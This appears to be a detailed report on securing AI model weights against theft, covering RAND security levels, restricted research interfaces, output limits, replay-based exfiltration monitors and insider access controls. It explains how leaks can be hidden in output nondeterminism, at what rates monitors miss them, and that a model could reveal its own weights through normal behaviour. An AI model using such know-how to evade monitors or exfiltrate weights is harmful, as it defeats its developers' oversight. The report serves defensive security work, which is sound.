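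Jain and colleagues propose CloakLM, a program that developers could use on existing hardware. Software normally stores a model's weights in large, orderly blocks, and an intruder who copies the memory can use that order to rebuild the model. CloakLM instead scatters the weights around the GPU's memory and loads the model's layers in random order. It also sends meaningless data between the processor and the GPU to slow down and confuse anyone copying or observing the traffic. The developer's software keeps a map of the scattered weights, so the model's answers don't change.

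The team tested CloakLM on three open models with 8, 14 and 30 billion weights. In about eight hours, they could copy a GPU's memory and rebuild up to 11 gigabytes of a model without CloakLM, but not even 64 megabytes with it. They also simulated an attacker who watches data travelling to the GPU, though this test used a simple program that sorts inputs into two categories, not a language model. Scrambling reduced the accuracy of the stolen model from about 90 to about 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing.

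| What the team measured | Result with CloakLM |
|---|---|
| Response time in normal use | No measurable change |
| Extra time to load the model | 9.1 seconds (8 billion weights), 16.1 seconds (14 billion), 35.5 seconds (30 billion) |
| Time to rearrange the weights in memory | About 1.5 seconds per GPU |
| Time for an attacker to copy 48 gigabytes | More than 8 minutes, up from about 45 seconds |

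Loading takes a little over a second longer per billion weights. If the delay kept growing at that rate, a model with a trillion weights would take almost 20 minutes longer to load, although loading parts of the model in parallel would shorten this. The developer can rearrange the weights again while the model is running, and doing so every 1,000 to 1,500 processing steps had little effect on speed.

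These drawbacks are small, but the protection is also limited. An intruder who copies the entire memory still has every weight, though in the wrong order. The team tested an attack by trying possible arrangements until the model produced a known correct answer, and a better method might need far fewer attempts. Jain and colleagues accept this, and aim to make theft expensive rather than impossible.

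CloakLM also relies on the host's software being trustworthy, including the hypervisor, the program that divides a physical server into virtual machines. The cloud company normally controls the hypervisor when a customer rents a virtual machine. CloakLM could therefore hinder another customer on the same hardware or someone tapping a cable, but the cloud company could use its hypervisor to bypass CloakLM and steal the weights.

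## Letting researchers use weights without being able to copy them

Confidential computing and sealed devices protect weights from the companies that host them. A developer's own researchers pose a different problem because they need to run, alter and examine the model. Under RAND's SL3 rules, even authorised researchers must use a restricted interface and may not read any copy of the weights directly, since anyone who can read a file can copy it.

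RAND described three designs: researchers can call only functions that the security team has reviewed, run any code but take out very little data, or work freely on an isolated network. Every way of accessing any copy of the weights must follow at least one of these designs, though a security team may reject a design it finds too weak or add its own.

### Reviewed functions

In the first design, researchers can use the model only through a small set of approved functions. The simplest takes text and returns tokens, and may also return the model's scores for the possible next tokens. This is enough for much research, such as measuring a model's abilities, comparing prompts or testing whether it refuses dangerous requests.

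Fine-tuning requires more than running the model. Training software first runs the model on an example, which is called the forward pass, and measures the error in the result. It then works back through the layers to calculate how the error would change if each number in the network changed slightly. This second step is called the backward pass, and the numbers it produces are called gradients.

RAND proposed one function for each step. The forward function takes embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent text inside the model, and returns the results of the final layer. The backward function takes gradients for the final layer and returns gradients for the inputs. Everything in between stays on the server. Researchers can therefore use their own data and their own measure of error, and can train small components that attach to either end of the model. If they want to change the model's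 own weights, the server presumably has to apply the updates itself and store the new version.

The reviewers have to consider what a function reveals when someone uses it many times. If a function returns a single weight, a program can call it until it has all of them. RAND gives this example, and warns that a function is also easy to abuse if it runs the model with any error measure the researcher supplies. It advises developers to keep the code that accesses the weights simple and to include as little outside software as possible. For very capable models, it also rules out a separate interface that bypasses the limits.

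Reviewed functions work well for routine evaluation and fine-tuning, where researchers know in advance what they need, but poorly for exploration. For example, neither fine-tuning function shows what happens in a middle layer, so a researcher who wants to see that has to wait while the security team reviews a new function.

### Any code, with a cap on output

The second design lets researchers run whatever code they like on the server that holds the weights, but limits how much data can leave. In RAND's example, the server has one connection that only accepts code and data and another that releases at most 400 kilobytes an hour. This works well when a large calculation produces a small result. A researcher can compare two checkpoints weight by weight, or alter a layer and test the effect, and then export the result as a table or chart.

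The design fails when researchers need to take out large results. If each layer of a model passes on 10,000 numbers for every token, at two bytes each, a record of one token at one layer takes up 20 KB. The cap would allow only 20 such records an hour, so researchers would have to do most of their analysis on the server. RAND expected developers to need new tools to send results compactly and to stop people from using up their allowance by accident.

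For a model of one terabyte (TB), the cap works out as

400 KB × 24 × 365 ≈ 3.5 gigabytes (GB) a year,

which is 0.35 per cent of the weights. A full copy would take about 285 years to leave. The rate is about 111 bytes a second. RAND gives it as about 100 bits a second, which appears to be a slip, since 100 bits a second would come to only 45 KB an hour.

RAND also suggested giving each approved researcher a quota of 1 GB a month, with a hard limit on the number of accounts, for example 50. Together, those accounts could release

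50 × 1 GB × 12 = 600 GB a year,

or 60 per cent of the weights. Even one account could release 1.2 per cent, which is more than the 1 per cent a year that RAND gave as an example of a limit for everyone combined. Fifty researchers are unlikely to conspire, but an intruder who takes over the software that manages the quotas would not need them to. Individual quotas therefore need a total cap as well, and a separate system should enforce it. The 400 KB cap would do this, but it allows only about 290 megabytes (MB) a month for everybody, so nobody could use a full quota. RAND presumably meant the two figures as alternatives.

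### Why a terabyte counts as a tenth of one

These percentages make the defence look stronger than it is, because a thief does not need every bit of the file. RAND advised developers to assume that the effective size of the weights is at most a tenth of the space they take up in memory.

RAND gave two main reasons. First, models still perform decently at four bits per weight, so a thief stealing a model that uses 16 could take only a quarter of the data. Second, many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides the network into parts and uses only some of them for each token. A quarter of such a model's weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. If both savings apply, 1 TB shrinks 16-fold, to about 63 GB. RAND expected people to find further savings, and *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) further weakens limits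 based on raw size.

| Limit | Data released in a year | Share of 1 TB | Share of an effective 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 KB an hour for the whole server | 3.5 GB | 0.35% | 3.5% |
| One account with 1 GB a month | 12 GB | 1.2% | 12% |
| 50 accounts with 1 GB a month each | 600 GB | 60% | 600%, or six copies |

RAND's example limit of 400 KB an hour is therefore too high for a 1 TB model by RAND's own advice. To release no more than 1 per cent of the model's effective size in a year, the server would have to send out less than about 114 KB an hour. Each of 50 researchers could then take out 1.7 MB a month, or roughly the text of three novels. That is enough for tables, charts and short samples of the model's writing, but little else.

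RAND doubted that as little as 1 per cent of a model's weights would be useful to anyone, but warned that this might change. It also noted that output limits may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous. A limit of 3.5 GB a year delays the theft of a large model for decades, but a thief could extract a 3.5 GB model within a year.

### Free use on an isolated network

Some work doesn't fit either design. An engineer looking for a fault may need to stop the model at any point, inspect any value in it and try something else. RAND's third design allows this on a computer or network with no outside connection. The developer disables the USB ports, Bluetooth and other links, and guards stop anyone from bringing storage or other electronic devices in or out.

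Inside the room, researchers can run any code and see unlimited output. The weights are protected because a person can carry away very little in memory or on paper. A typed page holds about 3 KB, so a terabyte of weights would fill more than 300 million pages.

RAND considered this design promising for work that needs the most flexibility, but said that it costs more and is harder to scale. A room has a fixed number of seats, and colleagues elsewhere cannot join in. As digital devices get smaller, it may also become harder to be sure that nobody is carrying one.

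RAND says that popular software for debugging and for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, fits none of the three designs because it gives full access to the weights. This is odd, since the isolated room allows any code. Presumably the problem is that researchers now use these tools on connected machines, so they would have to move either the tools or themselves into the room.

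RAND's proposal would let 50 GB a month leave an isolated SL5 network, which adds up to 600 GB a year. For a 1 TB model, that limit would provide little protection by itself, and most of the protection would come from requiring several people to approve each removal.

In the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues, researchers can send code and requests into a weight enclave from elsewhere on an isolated network, but hardware limits how fast data can come out. The limit should hold even if nobody notices an attempted theft. According to the draft, this works only if the model is substantially larger than the outputs people need, and other controls are needed where it is not. The enclaves are meant to support interpretability work, but the draft leaves open whether its proposed checks on running programs are practical for that work.

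### Why public services are harder to limit

RAND would limit output on only some interfaces at SL3, but at SL4 it would limit every continuous connection between the weights and the outside world, including the one that serves customers. Together, these connections might be allowed to release, for example, no more than 5 per cent of the size of the weights a year. The hardware would enforce this limit, perhaps through cables that cannot carry more data, so an intruder who took over the software could not raise it. RAND said the right threshold needed more research.

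For a 1 TB model, an output limit of 5 per cent of the model's size a year is 50 GB, or about 1,600 bytes a second. If each token is four bytes of text, the whole service could produce roughly 400 tokens a second. RAND's example of a limit for a single customer at SL3 is 100 tokens a second, so four customers could use the entire allowance. Basing the limit on the model's effective size would cut the service's total to 40 tokens a second.

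Brown and colleagues assume that an average user of a text service receives ten pages, or about 30 KB, a day. The limit would then allow about 4,600 users. Images use it up much faster. If each image is 1.5 MB, the service could produce about 90 a day across all its customers. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from the software that makes images, speech or video, so that a tight limit around the language model only has to let text through.

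Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a more hopeful calculation in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024). He compared a model's size with the amount of text it would write in its lifetime. To get the most capable model from a given training budget, a common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens of text per weight. If customers then had the model process vastly more text than that, the developer would have done better to spend more on training. Greenblatt concluded that a developer's best model might write only about as many tokens as it has weights.

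He also proposed compressing the answers with the help of a second, weaker model that the developer could afford to lose:

1. An outer data centre receives a customer's question and passes it to an inner data centre, which holds the strong model.
2. The strong model writes an answer. The weak model, which developers would train to imitate it, predicts each token of that answer.
3. The inner data centre sends out only the information needed to correct the weak model's predictions. A token that the weak model expected takes up almost no space.
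4. The outer data centre has its own copy of the weak model. It makes the same predictions, applies the corrections and sends the full answer to the customer.

Greenblatt thought that this might reduce a token to 0.1 bits, although he called himself radically uncertain. A 1 TB model with two bytes per weight has 500 billion weights. If it generated 500 billion tokens, they would take up 2 TB as ordinary text but only about 6 GB after compression. But Greenblatt allowed that customers might use a model for up to 100 times as many tokens as it was trained on. If the model generated that many, even the compressed output would take up more than 12 TB. The proposal's success therefore depends on figures that only the developers have.

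At 0.1 bits a token, the SL4 limit would support around 1.5 million of the ten-page users. Brown and colleagues assume 100 million daily users for a service like GPT-4's. A limit as strict as 5 per cent a year would therefore suit a government service or a model with few customers, but not the largest public ones. It would suit cheaper models even less, because developers design them to write very large amounts of text.

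Redwood Research's proposal also includes ways to send less data out of the inner data centre. Customers already have their own questions, so the centre doesn't need to return them. It can also hold back rejected drafts and, in most cases, the model's intermediate reasoning. Researchers who use the model heavily could work in a middle zone next to the inner data centre, with a separate limit on what leaves the zone. The results of many experiments would never need to leave it.

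A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* objected that an attacker could spread a leak over many customers' sessions. If each session leaked 128 bytes of a 0.64 TB model, the theft would take about 500 months at ten million sessions a month, but only five months at a billion. The reply was that the approach needs total output to be of roughly the same scale as the weights. That is a fair answer for a service with little traffic, but it accepts that the objection holds for a very busy one.

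An output limit also doesn't stop an intruder from using the model inside the data centre without removing the weights. Greenblatt considered this a serious problem, but probably much less harmful than theft of the weights, because the developer can still discover the intruder and end the access.

### Anthropic's limits and the dispute among experts

Anthropic, which runs a large public service, reported in May 2025 that it had put output limits in place as part of its ASL-3 protections. It described the limits as preliminary and, unlike most of its other measures, experimental. The company can block unusual traffic that might be a theft.

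Anthropic had not yet lowered the limits as far as it wanted. It expected them to eventually make it very difficult to take the weights undetected, even for an attacker who had broken deep into its systems. Work on the limits had already forced the company to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which made suspicious traffic easier to spot. Anthropic also said it might one day have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection, and that the limits were a step towards this.

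RAND's SL4 cap of 5 per cent a year would hold even if nobody noticed the theft, whereas Anthropic's limits appear to depend on a person or program noticing it in time. Anthropic did not publish its rate, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft would take.

RAND reported heated debate about output limits among the experts it interviewed. Supporters thought the limits would be extremely useful and have little effect on legitimate work. Opponents thought they would severely harm that work and be ineffective anyway.

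The two camps may partly have had different systems in mind. Useful results from a research server are often small, and a strict cap there would leave many years to discover a theft. On a busy public service, a cap that strict would turn away nearly all customers, while a looser one might allow a theft within months. Greenblatt's estimates were modest for an advocate. He saw a 25 per cent chance that limits could fairly cheaply stop any theft that did not involve physically entering the data centre, and a 60 per cent chance that compressing and restricting outputs would at least be a useful line of defence. He noted that he was not a security expert and that no expert had reviewed the post.

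A limit only slows a theft, as critics rightly say, but delay has some value. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, point out that a very fast leak may finish before anyone can respond. A leak that takes days or weeks gives the security team a chance to stop it, and if it takes months or years, the model may have lost its value by the time the thief has it. That last benefit matters less if the concern is misuse.

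The case for output limits is therefore strong for research systems but much weaker for large public services, where other defences are also needed.

### Changing the weights to make theft harder

Brown and colleagues tested three defences that alter the weights. They first fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion weights to make it harder to compress. The gain was only 3 to 10 per cent and varied between measurements. A developer that already assumes compression can make the weights effectively ten times smaller gains almost nothing from such a change.

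The second defence periodically rearranges the weights without changing how the model behaves, so that pieces stolen at different times should not fit together. Greenblatt's post also suggested this. Brown and colleagues found that an attacker could undo the changes, and they recovered a useful layer with little computing power. Recovering a whole model at once was much harder. The defence might slow a thief down, but a developer should not rely on it.

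They had more success with watermarks. A watermark is a hidden signature in the weights that records where a copy was and when. On one layer of a model, it took a tenth of a second to compute, and the team could still read the full signature after further fine-tuning. They did not test it against someone deliberately trying to remove it. A watermark can't prevent theft, but a developer could use it to match a stolen file to an entry in its copy register, and so work out which site to investigate.

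### Checking that answers are genuine

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, separates controls that measure only how much data moves from those that examine its content. An output limit measures only the amount, so it cannot distinguish a customer's answer from one in which an intruder has hidden pieces of the weights.

Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, developed a check on the content. A language model normally picks each token partly at random, but the random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. Someone with the same model, question and seed should be able to reproduce the answer almost exactly. The check works as follows:

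1. The system that passes answers to customers records each question, answer and seed, along with the version of the model.
2. A separate, trusted server picks some of these records at random and runs them again.
3. If the tokens differ by more than ordinary variation can explain, the security team investigates.

The check takes less computing time than producing the original answer, because the trusted server can examine every token of a finished answer at once instead of writing them one by one. The check can also reveal ordinary faults in the service.

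Outputs can vary without any tampering, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on their workload, and this can change the result when two tokens have nearly equal scores. An intruder can try to hide data among these small differences, so the check limits a leak but doesn't stop it completely. On a model with 30 billion weights, Rinberg and colleagues reduced the share of output that could carry hidden data to less than 0.5 per cent, with a false-alarm rate below 1 per cent. In their example, stealing a 1 TB model from a service that sends out about a terabyte a day would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

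Using RAND's smaller effective size reduces the 200 days to about 20. A security team could still act in that time, but only if it found other signs of the intruder, because the calculation covers leaks too small for the check to flag. The check is more valuable when combined with an output limit. If only 0.5 per cent of the output can carry stolen data, a service could send out 200 times as much text for the same risk, which would raise the limit in the SL4 example from 400 tokens a second to about 80,000.

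These results hold only if the trusted server is free of intruders, nobody alters the records, and the intruder cannot predict which answers the server will check. Rinberg and colleagues also assume that no data escapes by another route, such as the timing of messages or a stolen disk. Their check detects tampering with the service around the model, but it would not catch a model that revealed its own weights as part of its normal behaviour.

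Deciding when to raise the alarm is a further difficulty. If a security team reacts to every odd token, it will eventually accuse an honest server. In tests on four open models by Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, between 41 and 87 per cent of honest answers contained at least one token that differed on replay. Their solution is to add up weak evidence over many answers. They start with a score of 1 and, after each answer, multiply it by

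1 + λ(*A* − *q*).

Here *A* is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious difference and 0 otherwise, *q* is the highest rate of such differences expected from honest traffic, and λ sets how much each answer changes the score. The score rises after a suspicious answer and falls after a normal one, so it keeps climbing only if suspicious answers stay more common than expected. The monitor keeps seven of these scores, with different definitions of "suspicious", and raises the alarm when their average reaches 200. For an honest server, the chance of ever reaching 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitoring lasts. Allowing for errors in estimating *q*, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 per cent. This guarantee holds only while customers' questions and the server's software resemble those used to set *q*, so a developer may have to measure *q* again after an update.

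The team created 1,000 sequences of 250 answers for each test by resampling a smaller set of recorded answers. When the intruder did not know the seeds, the monitor caught every sequence on all four models, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and it never flagged an honest server. The team also tested a simple alarm based on Rinberg and colleagues' way of classifying single tokens. It never detected this attack, and it flagged the honest server every time. The comparison is a little unfair, because Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how to combine tokens over time.

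An intruder who knew the seeds was much harder to catch. The monitor caught every sequence that leaked 0.026 bits per token on one model, but none on another, even at 0.030 bits per token. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues attribute this to the second model's outputs varying more even without a leak, which makes leaks harder to detect. A developer can therefore make the monitor more sensitive by running its models more consistently. It should also keep the seeds away from the servers that produce the answers where possible.

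At 0.03 bits per token, a 1 TB model would take about 270 trillion tokens to leak, or 27 trillion if the model were a tenth of the size. Stealing the weights at that rate would be very slow, but a 256-bit encryption key could leak in about 8,500 tokens, the length of a few long answers. A server that produces text for customers should therefore never hold a key that also unlocks copies of the weights elsewhere.

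## Deciding who gets access and for how long

Restricted interfaces limit what a researcher can take out, but a developer still has to decide who may use each interface, for how long, and who else must approve that access. The developer also has to count the people who already have access, and most of the obvious ways of counting miss some of them.

### Who counts as having access

A list of the people with access has to include everyone who can open the weights file, key holders, administrators, and anyone who can change the code around the model. An engineer who maintains the software that runs the model may not have permission to read the file, but the software does read it, and a small change to the code could send the contents somewhere else.

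At RAND's Security Level 2 (SL2), "sensitive interactions" include direct access to the weights, any code that can access them, and any code or settings that affect the system's security. Staff must confirm their identity with a physical security key for every such interaction, or at least whenever a short time, such as a minute, has passed since they last did so. SL2 still gives access to the whole relevant development team, so the list of people with access becomes more complete but not much shorter.

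The number of people who can get a model's weights on their own is more informative than the number with permission to read them, and a developer can reduce it without taking anyone off a project. Suppose ten researchers can read the weights, five other employees can release the model's keys, eight administrators can change permissions, and 40 engineers can edit the code around the model. If each of them can act alone, 63 people could leak the weights. If the developer requires a second person to approve every code change, the 40 engineers can no longer act alone, and the number falls to 23.

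Programs, including AI agents that work on behalf of staff, also have permissions. RAND's SL2 rules require the security team to track what people, devices, services and processes can access.

### RAND's caps and the dispute over them

In August 2024, Sella Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that hundreds of people had access to the weights even at the companies he thought took security most seriously. He called this far too many, but accepted that the companies in some sense needed to give that many people access, because those who build models, run the infrastructure and study what happens inside the network all work with the weights.

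At SL3, RAND sets a separate cap for each kind of access:

| Kind of access | Maximum number of people | What stops them from taking the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Running any code on the weights, with limited output | 100 | The output limit |
| Working freely on an isolated network | 50 | Guards, and the lack of any outside connection |
| Making full copies | 20 | Several people must approve each copying |

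RAND does not explain how it arrived at these figures or whether one person may be in more than one group, so the total could be anywhere from 100 to 170 people. It also does not cap the number of people who can release keys, edit the interface's code or use reviewed functions, though it reserves reviewed functions for people with a concrete need. A developer could therefore meet all three caps and still give many people indirect access.

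RAND also says that no third-party service should have access to the weights at SL3. That is hard to reconcile with a cloud company running the model on the developer's behalf.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed more about how many people should have access than about most other questions. Some strongly asserted that weights cannot be secure unless developers cut the number drastically, for example to the low tens. Others said such a cut was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND's caps fall between the two positions, allowing up to 20 people to copy the weights and up to 100 to run their own code.

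Much of the disagreement depends on what access allows a person to do. RAND argues that better interfaces let more people work with the weights without making theft much easier. This is persuasive, but developers have to build those interfaces first. In 2024, common debugging and interpretability tools still needed full access, so a developer that immediately cut its access list to 20 people would have stopped a good deal of research. The experts who called the cut infeasible were probably right about the tools of the time, but hundreds of people may not always need to read the weights. RAND reports no data from either side on how often people with access leak anything.

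### What each extra person adds to the risk

Without such data, a simple model can at least show how the number of people affects the risk. Count a person as compromised if they decide to leak the weights, give in to bribes or threats, or lose control of their account to an outsider. Suppose that each of *n* people has the same chance *p* of being compromised in a year, and that what happens to one does not affect the others. Then

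chance of at least one compromise = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 0.1 per cent, the annual risk is about 39 per cent with 500 people and about 2 per cent with 20.

Under two-party authorisation, one compromised person is not enough, because somebody else has to approve the request. If honest approvers always refuse bad requests, an attacker needs two people:

chance of at least two compromises = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ − *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹.

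The chance of a double compromise is about 9 per cent with 500 people on the access list and 0.02 per cent with 20. Cutting the list from 500 to 20 makes a single compromise about 20 times less likely but a double compromise nearly 500 times less likely, because 500 people form 124,750 possible pairs and 20 form only 190.

A shorter access list and two-party authorisation can partly replace each other. Just over 210 people with two-party authorisation carry the same 2 per cent risk as 20 people who can each act alone. A developer that cannot yet shorten its list therefore gains a lot from requiring a second approver. But 500 people who need a second approver still carry more risk than 20 who can act alone.

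### How well the model holds up

The results depend heavily on the assumed rate of 0.1 per cent. Nevo's figure of 98 per cent trust in each employee implies a 2 per cent chance per person, although he gave no time period. At that rate, the risk from 20 people is 33 per cent if each can act alone and 6 per cent if a second person must approve. The comparison between long and short lists is more reliable than the absolute figures, which deserve little trust, but it depends on three further assumptions.

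Two-party authorisation depends on attentive approvers. A busy colleague may well approve a plausible request from someone they know. If honest approvers accept half of all bad requests, two-party authorisation only halves the risk for a group of 20, from 2 to 1 per cent. A compromised employee could also ask several colleagues until one agrees, unless the system warns the security team about requests that someone has already refused.

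Compromises also need to be independent, and often they aren't. One phishing email can fool several employees, a dishonest employee can recruit a friend, and an attacker who takes over the system that manages accounts may not need to compromise any employee. RAND evidently expected attackers to control several employees' devices at once. At SL4, it requires a delay (24 hours, for example) before a change to the interface's code takes effect, so that an intruder with two stolen devices cannot propose a change from one and approve it from the other overnight.

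The table shows how much these two problems matter. In the last row, approvers are attentive, but there is a 1 per cent chance each year that an attacker takes over the approval system.

| Yearly chance of a leak if... | 500 people | 100 people | 20 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| One compromised person is enough | 39% | 10% | 2% |
| Two are needed and honest approvers refuse every bad request | 9% | 0.5% | 0.02% |
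| Two are needed, but honest approvers accept half of bad requests | 24% | 5% | 1% |
| Two are needed, but an attacker may take over the approval system | 10% | 1.5% | 1% |

When 500 people have access, the length of the list is the main problem under every assumption, but when only 20 do, nearly all of the remaining risk comes from careless approvals and from the approval system. A developer with a short list would therefore reduce its risk more by strengthening that system and checking how carefully people approve requests than by removing another five names.

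The model also assumes that everyone is equally likely to be compromised, but attackers choose their targets. Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris the example of Ana Montes, who had a clerical job at the US Department of Justice and spoke openly against US policy in Central America. Cuban intelligence noticed and contacted her. From 1985 to 2001, she passed secrets to Cuba while working inside the US intelligence community.

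Nevo said that recruiters often adapt their story to what a person already believes. An employee who wants AI to be open to everyone might hear from an organisation that claims to share that goal, and one who thinks companies are too secretive might hear from someone posing as a journalist. Recruiters may start by asking for something harmless, then for something slightly improper, and later use that improper favour to blackmail the person. Some governments threaten people's families. An attacker who can approach only ten people can do so whether 500 people have access or 20, so shortening the access list may help less than it does in the model. A shorter list still gives the attacker less choice, and the ten most vulnerable people out of 500 are probably easier to recruit than the ten most vulnerable out of 20.

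Unequal risk also affects whose access a developer should remove first. If two of the 20 people are administrators with a 1 per cent chance of compromise each, the group's total risk rises from 2 to 3.7 per cent, and the two administrators account for about half of it. Removing two ordinary researchers would hardly reduce the total.

In one respect the model overstates the risk under two-party authorisation. Two people compromised in the same year may never be compromised at the same time, and one may not be allowed to approve the other's requests. But overlap is more likely in cases like Montes's, where someone stays compromised for 16 years.

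### An access request at Anthropic

By May 2025, Anthropic had automated the two-party control that it recommended in 2023. A request for access to model weights goes through four steps:

1. The employee proves their identity with a physical security key.
2. They give a reason for needing access.
3. A second person authorises the request at the time it is made.
4. The system grants access for a limited period and then withdraws it automatically.

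The physical key stops someone who has stolen only a password. The approver can judge the written reason, and investigators can compare it with what the employee later did. Colleagues authorise access at the time of the request, so they cannot approve a month of it in advance and forget about it. Anthropic argues that the procedure makes the takeover of a single account less likely to expose the weights and leaves the security team with less activity to monitor.

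Automatic expiry greatly reduces the number of accounts that can reach the weights at any moment. Suppose 100 people each need access for four hours a week. With permanent permissions, an intruder could use any of the 100 accounts at any time. With permissions that last only as long as the work, the average number of accounts with access is

100 × 4 ÷ 168 ≈ 2.4.

An intruder who controls one of the other accounts has to make a request and get past an approver.

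Setting access to expire does little if someone can copy the weights before then. At one gigabit per second, a one-terabyte model takes a little over two hours to transfer, so even a half-day permission is long enough to copy it. Time limits work best when combined with an output limit or another restricted interface.

Anthropic has not published how long access lasts, how many employees may request it, who may approve it or how often approvers refuse. A teammate acting as approver can tell whether a request makes sense but may be reluctant to question a friend, while a security officer is more independent but may not know whether an experiment needs the weights. Under RAND's SL3 rules, security staff also review any sensitive action beforehand, and RAND accepts that this may cause significant delay.

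The refusal rate would be hard to interpret even if Anthropic published it. Few refusals could mean that approvers are careless, or that employees ask only when they have a good reason. The security team could test approvers better by submitting false requests and counting how many are approved. Companies already test staff similarly with fake phishing emails, a practice RAND recommends from SL2 upwards.

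Two-party rules also have to apply to code, or a single engineer could change the software that enforces them. At SL3, RAND wants at least two people to approve every update to sensitive code, and warns developers to close ways around the rule, such as a command that forces a change through or direct access to the files. Anthropic's published rule is less strict. It requires extra reviews for some changes to the code that handles weights and security, a cryptographic signature on every change, and named teams responsible for critical parts. Anthropic also uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. This saves reviewers time, but Claude's review would not count as the second person's approval that RAND calls for.

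### Removing permissions and planning for emergencies

Permissions tend to accumulate. An engineer gets access for one project, moves to another team and gets more, and nobody removes the old permission because it causes no visible trouble. Least privilege therefore requires removing permissions people no longer need, as well as limiting what they are first given.

RAND's requirements become stricter with each level. At SL1, a developer can base permissions on a few broad roles, such as engineering or human resources. This is easy to run, but it gives every engineer the same access, including those who never work with the weights. At SL2, the security team records who and what can access each resource, and frequently removes permissions that are no longer needed. At SL3, nobody has permanent access, and people have to renew their permissions periodically.

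RAND does not say how often permissions should be renewed. A yearly renewal would meet the wording, though it would leave an unused permission open for months. Renewal can also become a formality if a manager receives a list of 40 names and confirms them all. Permissions that expire after each task avoid both problems, because a permission that everyone forgets about lapses instead of staying in place. They also generate more requests, and people who have to approve many a day may stop reading them. A sensible compromise is to grant longer permissions for low-risk interfaces and short ones for direct access and copying, so that approvers see fewer requests and take each one more seriously.

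If the public-facing service fails at three in the morning, the engineer who can repair it may need access immediately, while the usual approver is asleep. A developer that has not planned for this will probably leave a few people with permanent emergency ("break glass") access.

Requiring a second approver does not have to slow down an emergency response. RAND's SL2 rules already require a qualified security team to be on call at all hours, and someone on that team could approve emergency requests. The emergency permission should expire like any other, and the security team can review afterwards what the engineer did with it. It is harder to plan for a failure of the approval system itself. One solution is to split an emergency login into two parts, each held by a different person, so that nobody can use it alone.

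At SL5, where RAND allows no emergency access to keys, staff may not break a security rule even when the system is down. For example, they may not connect an outside device to the isolated network to diagnose a critical fault. This prevents an attacker from getting around the rules by causing an emergency. However, a service might stay down for a long time, which a government may tolerate more easily than a company with paying customers.

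### Vetting the people on the list

Shortening the access list reduces the number of people who could leak the weights, and vetting aims to reduce the chance that any one of them will. In the risk model, halving each person's risk has almost the same effect as halving the number of people. With a second approver, either change makes a leak about a quarter as likely when the group is small.

At SL3, RAND calls for background checks on all employees, and for extensive screening every six months of anyone with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. Repeating the checks makes sense because someone who was trustworthy when hired may become easier for an attacker to recruit after falling into debt, becoming angry with the company or receiving threats. But an employee may still be approached a week after passing every check. Screening is also less reliable at catching a candidate whom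 a foreign intelligence service has trained and sent to apply. Nevo thought this was rare, but told Rodriguez and Harris that nobody outside the intelligence world knows how often it happens.

RAND relies at least as much on colleagues to notice warning signs. It cites a US Department of Defense study of employees convicted of taking data out of their organisations, which found that in almost 40 per cent of cases people had noticed worrying behaviour, or a change in behaviour, before the arrest. This supports RAND's advice to teach staff what to look for and make reporting easy. In the remaining cases, more than 60 per cent, there is no record of anyone noticing. The study covers only people who were caught, and worrying behaviour is easier to recognise after an arrest.

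Other SL3 measures are meant as deterrents. The developer tells employees that it monitors their use of the weights, warns them that it will prosecute anyone who tampers with sensitive systems, and may ask them to sign a statement acknowledging this. These warnings are easy to give and may discourage someone tempted by money, but they are unlikely to deter an employee whose family is in danger.

At SL4, RAND divides vetting into two tiers. Everyone with access to internal systems falls under a programme that meets the US government's standard for organisations handling classified data. People with direct access to the weights fall under something comparable to the Personnel Reliability Program, which the US military uses for people who work with nuclear weapons. The second tier includes some monitoring of employees and, if possible, help from counterintelligence agencies. RAND also suggests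 occasional integrity tests. It admits that it is unclear how well these tests predict misconduct, but says that at least some kinds deter it.

A company could perhaps put 50 people through a vetting programme designed for nuclear weapons staff, but probably not 500, and many researchers would refuse to take part. Vetting this strict is therefore practical only if few people have access, so the caps and the vetting rules depend on each other.

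At SL5, RAND adds physical protection and counterintelligence support for senior officials and people who handle sensitive material, to make them harder to threaten or extort. It also bars anyone from working with the system alone, even with full authorisation. Both measures address well-meaning employees who act under duress, whom no background check can identify in advance.

### The insiders Anthropic's standard excluded

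A developer may decide that some insiders are too hard to stop and exclude them from the threats it promises to protect against. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) did so in version 2.2, effective 14 May 2025.

The policy distinguished "basic" from "sophisticated" insiders by their access to systems that process model weights, not by their skill. A basic insider has no permanent or time-limited access, while a sophisticated insider has permanent access or can request temporary access. Anthropic promised robust controls against basic insiders, but excluded sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders from the standard. The previous version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

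| Insider | Before 14 May 2025 | From 14 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Employee with no access to systems that process weights | Covered | Covered |
| Employee who has or can request such access, and acts for money or out of anger | Covered | Excluded |
| Employee working for a state | Excluded only if highly sophisticated | Excluded |

The phrase "can request" widens the exclusion. Under two-party control, employees ask for access each time they need the weights, and everyone eligible to ask counts as a sophisticated insider, even if they have never been approved. Two-party control therefore reduces the number of people with access at any moment without shrinking the excluded group. RAND's SL3, despite the similar name, explicitly covers disgruntled employees, so a company could meet Anthropic's ASL-3 standard without meeting RAND's SL3.

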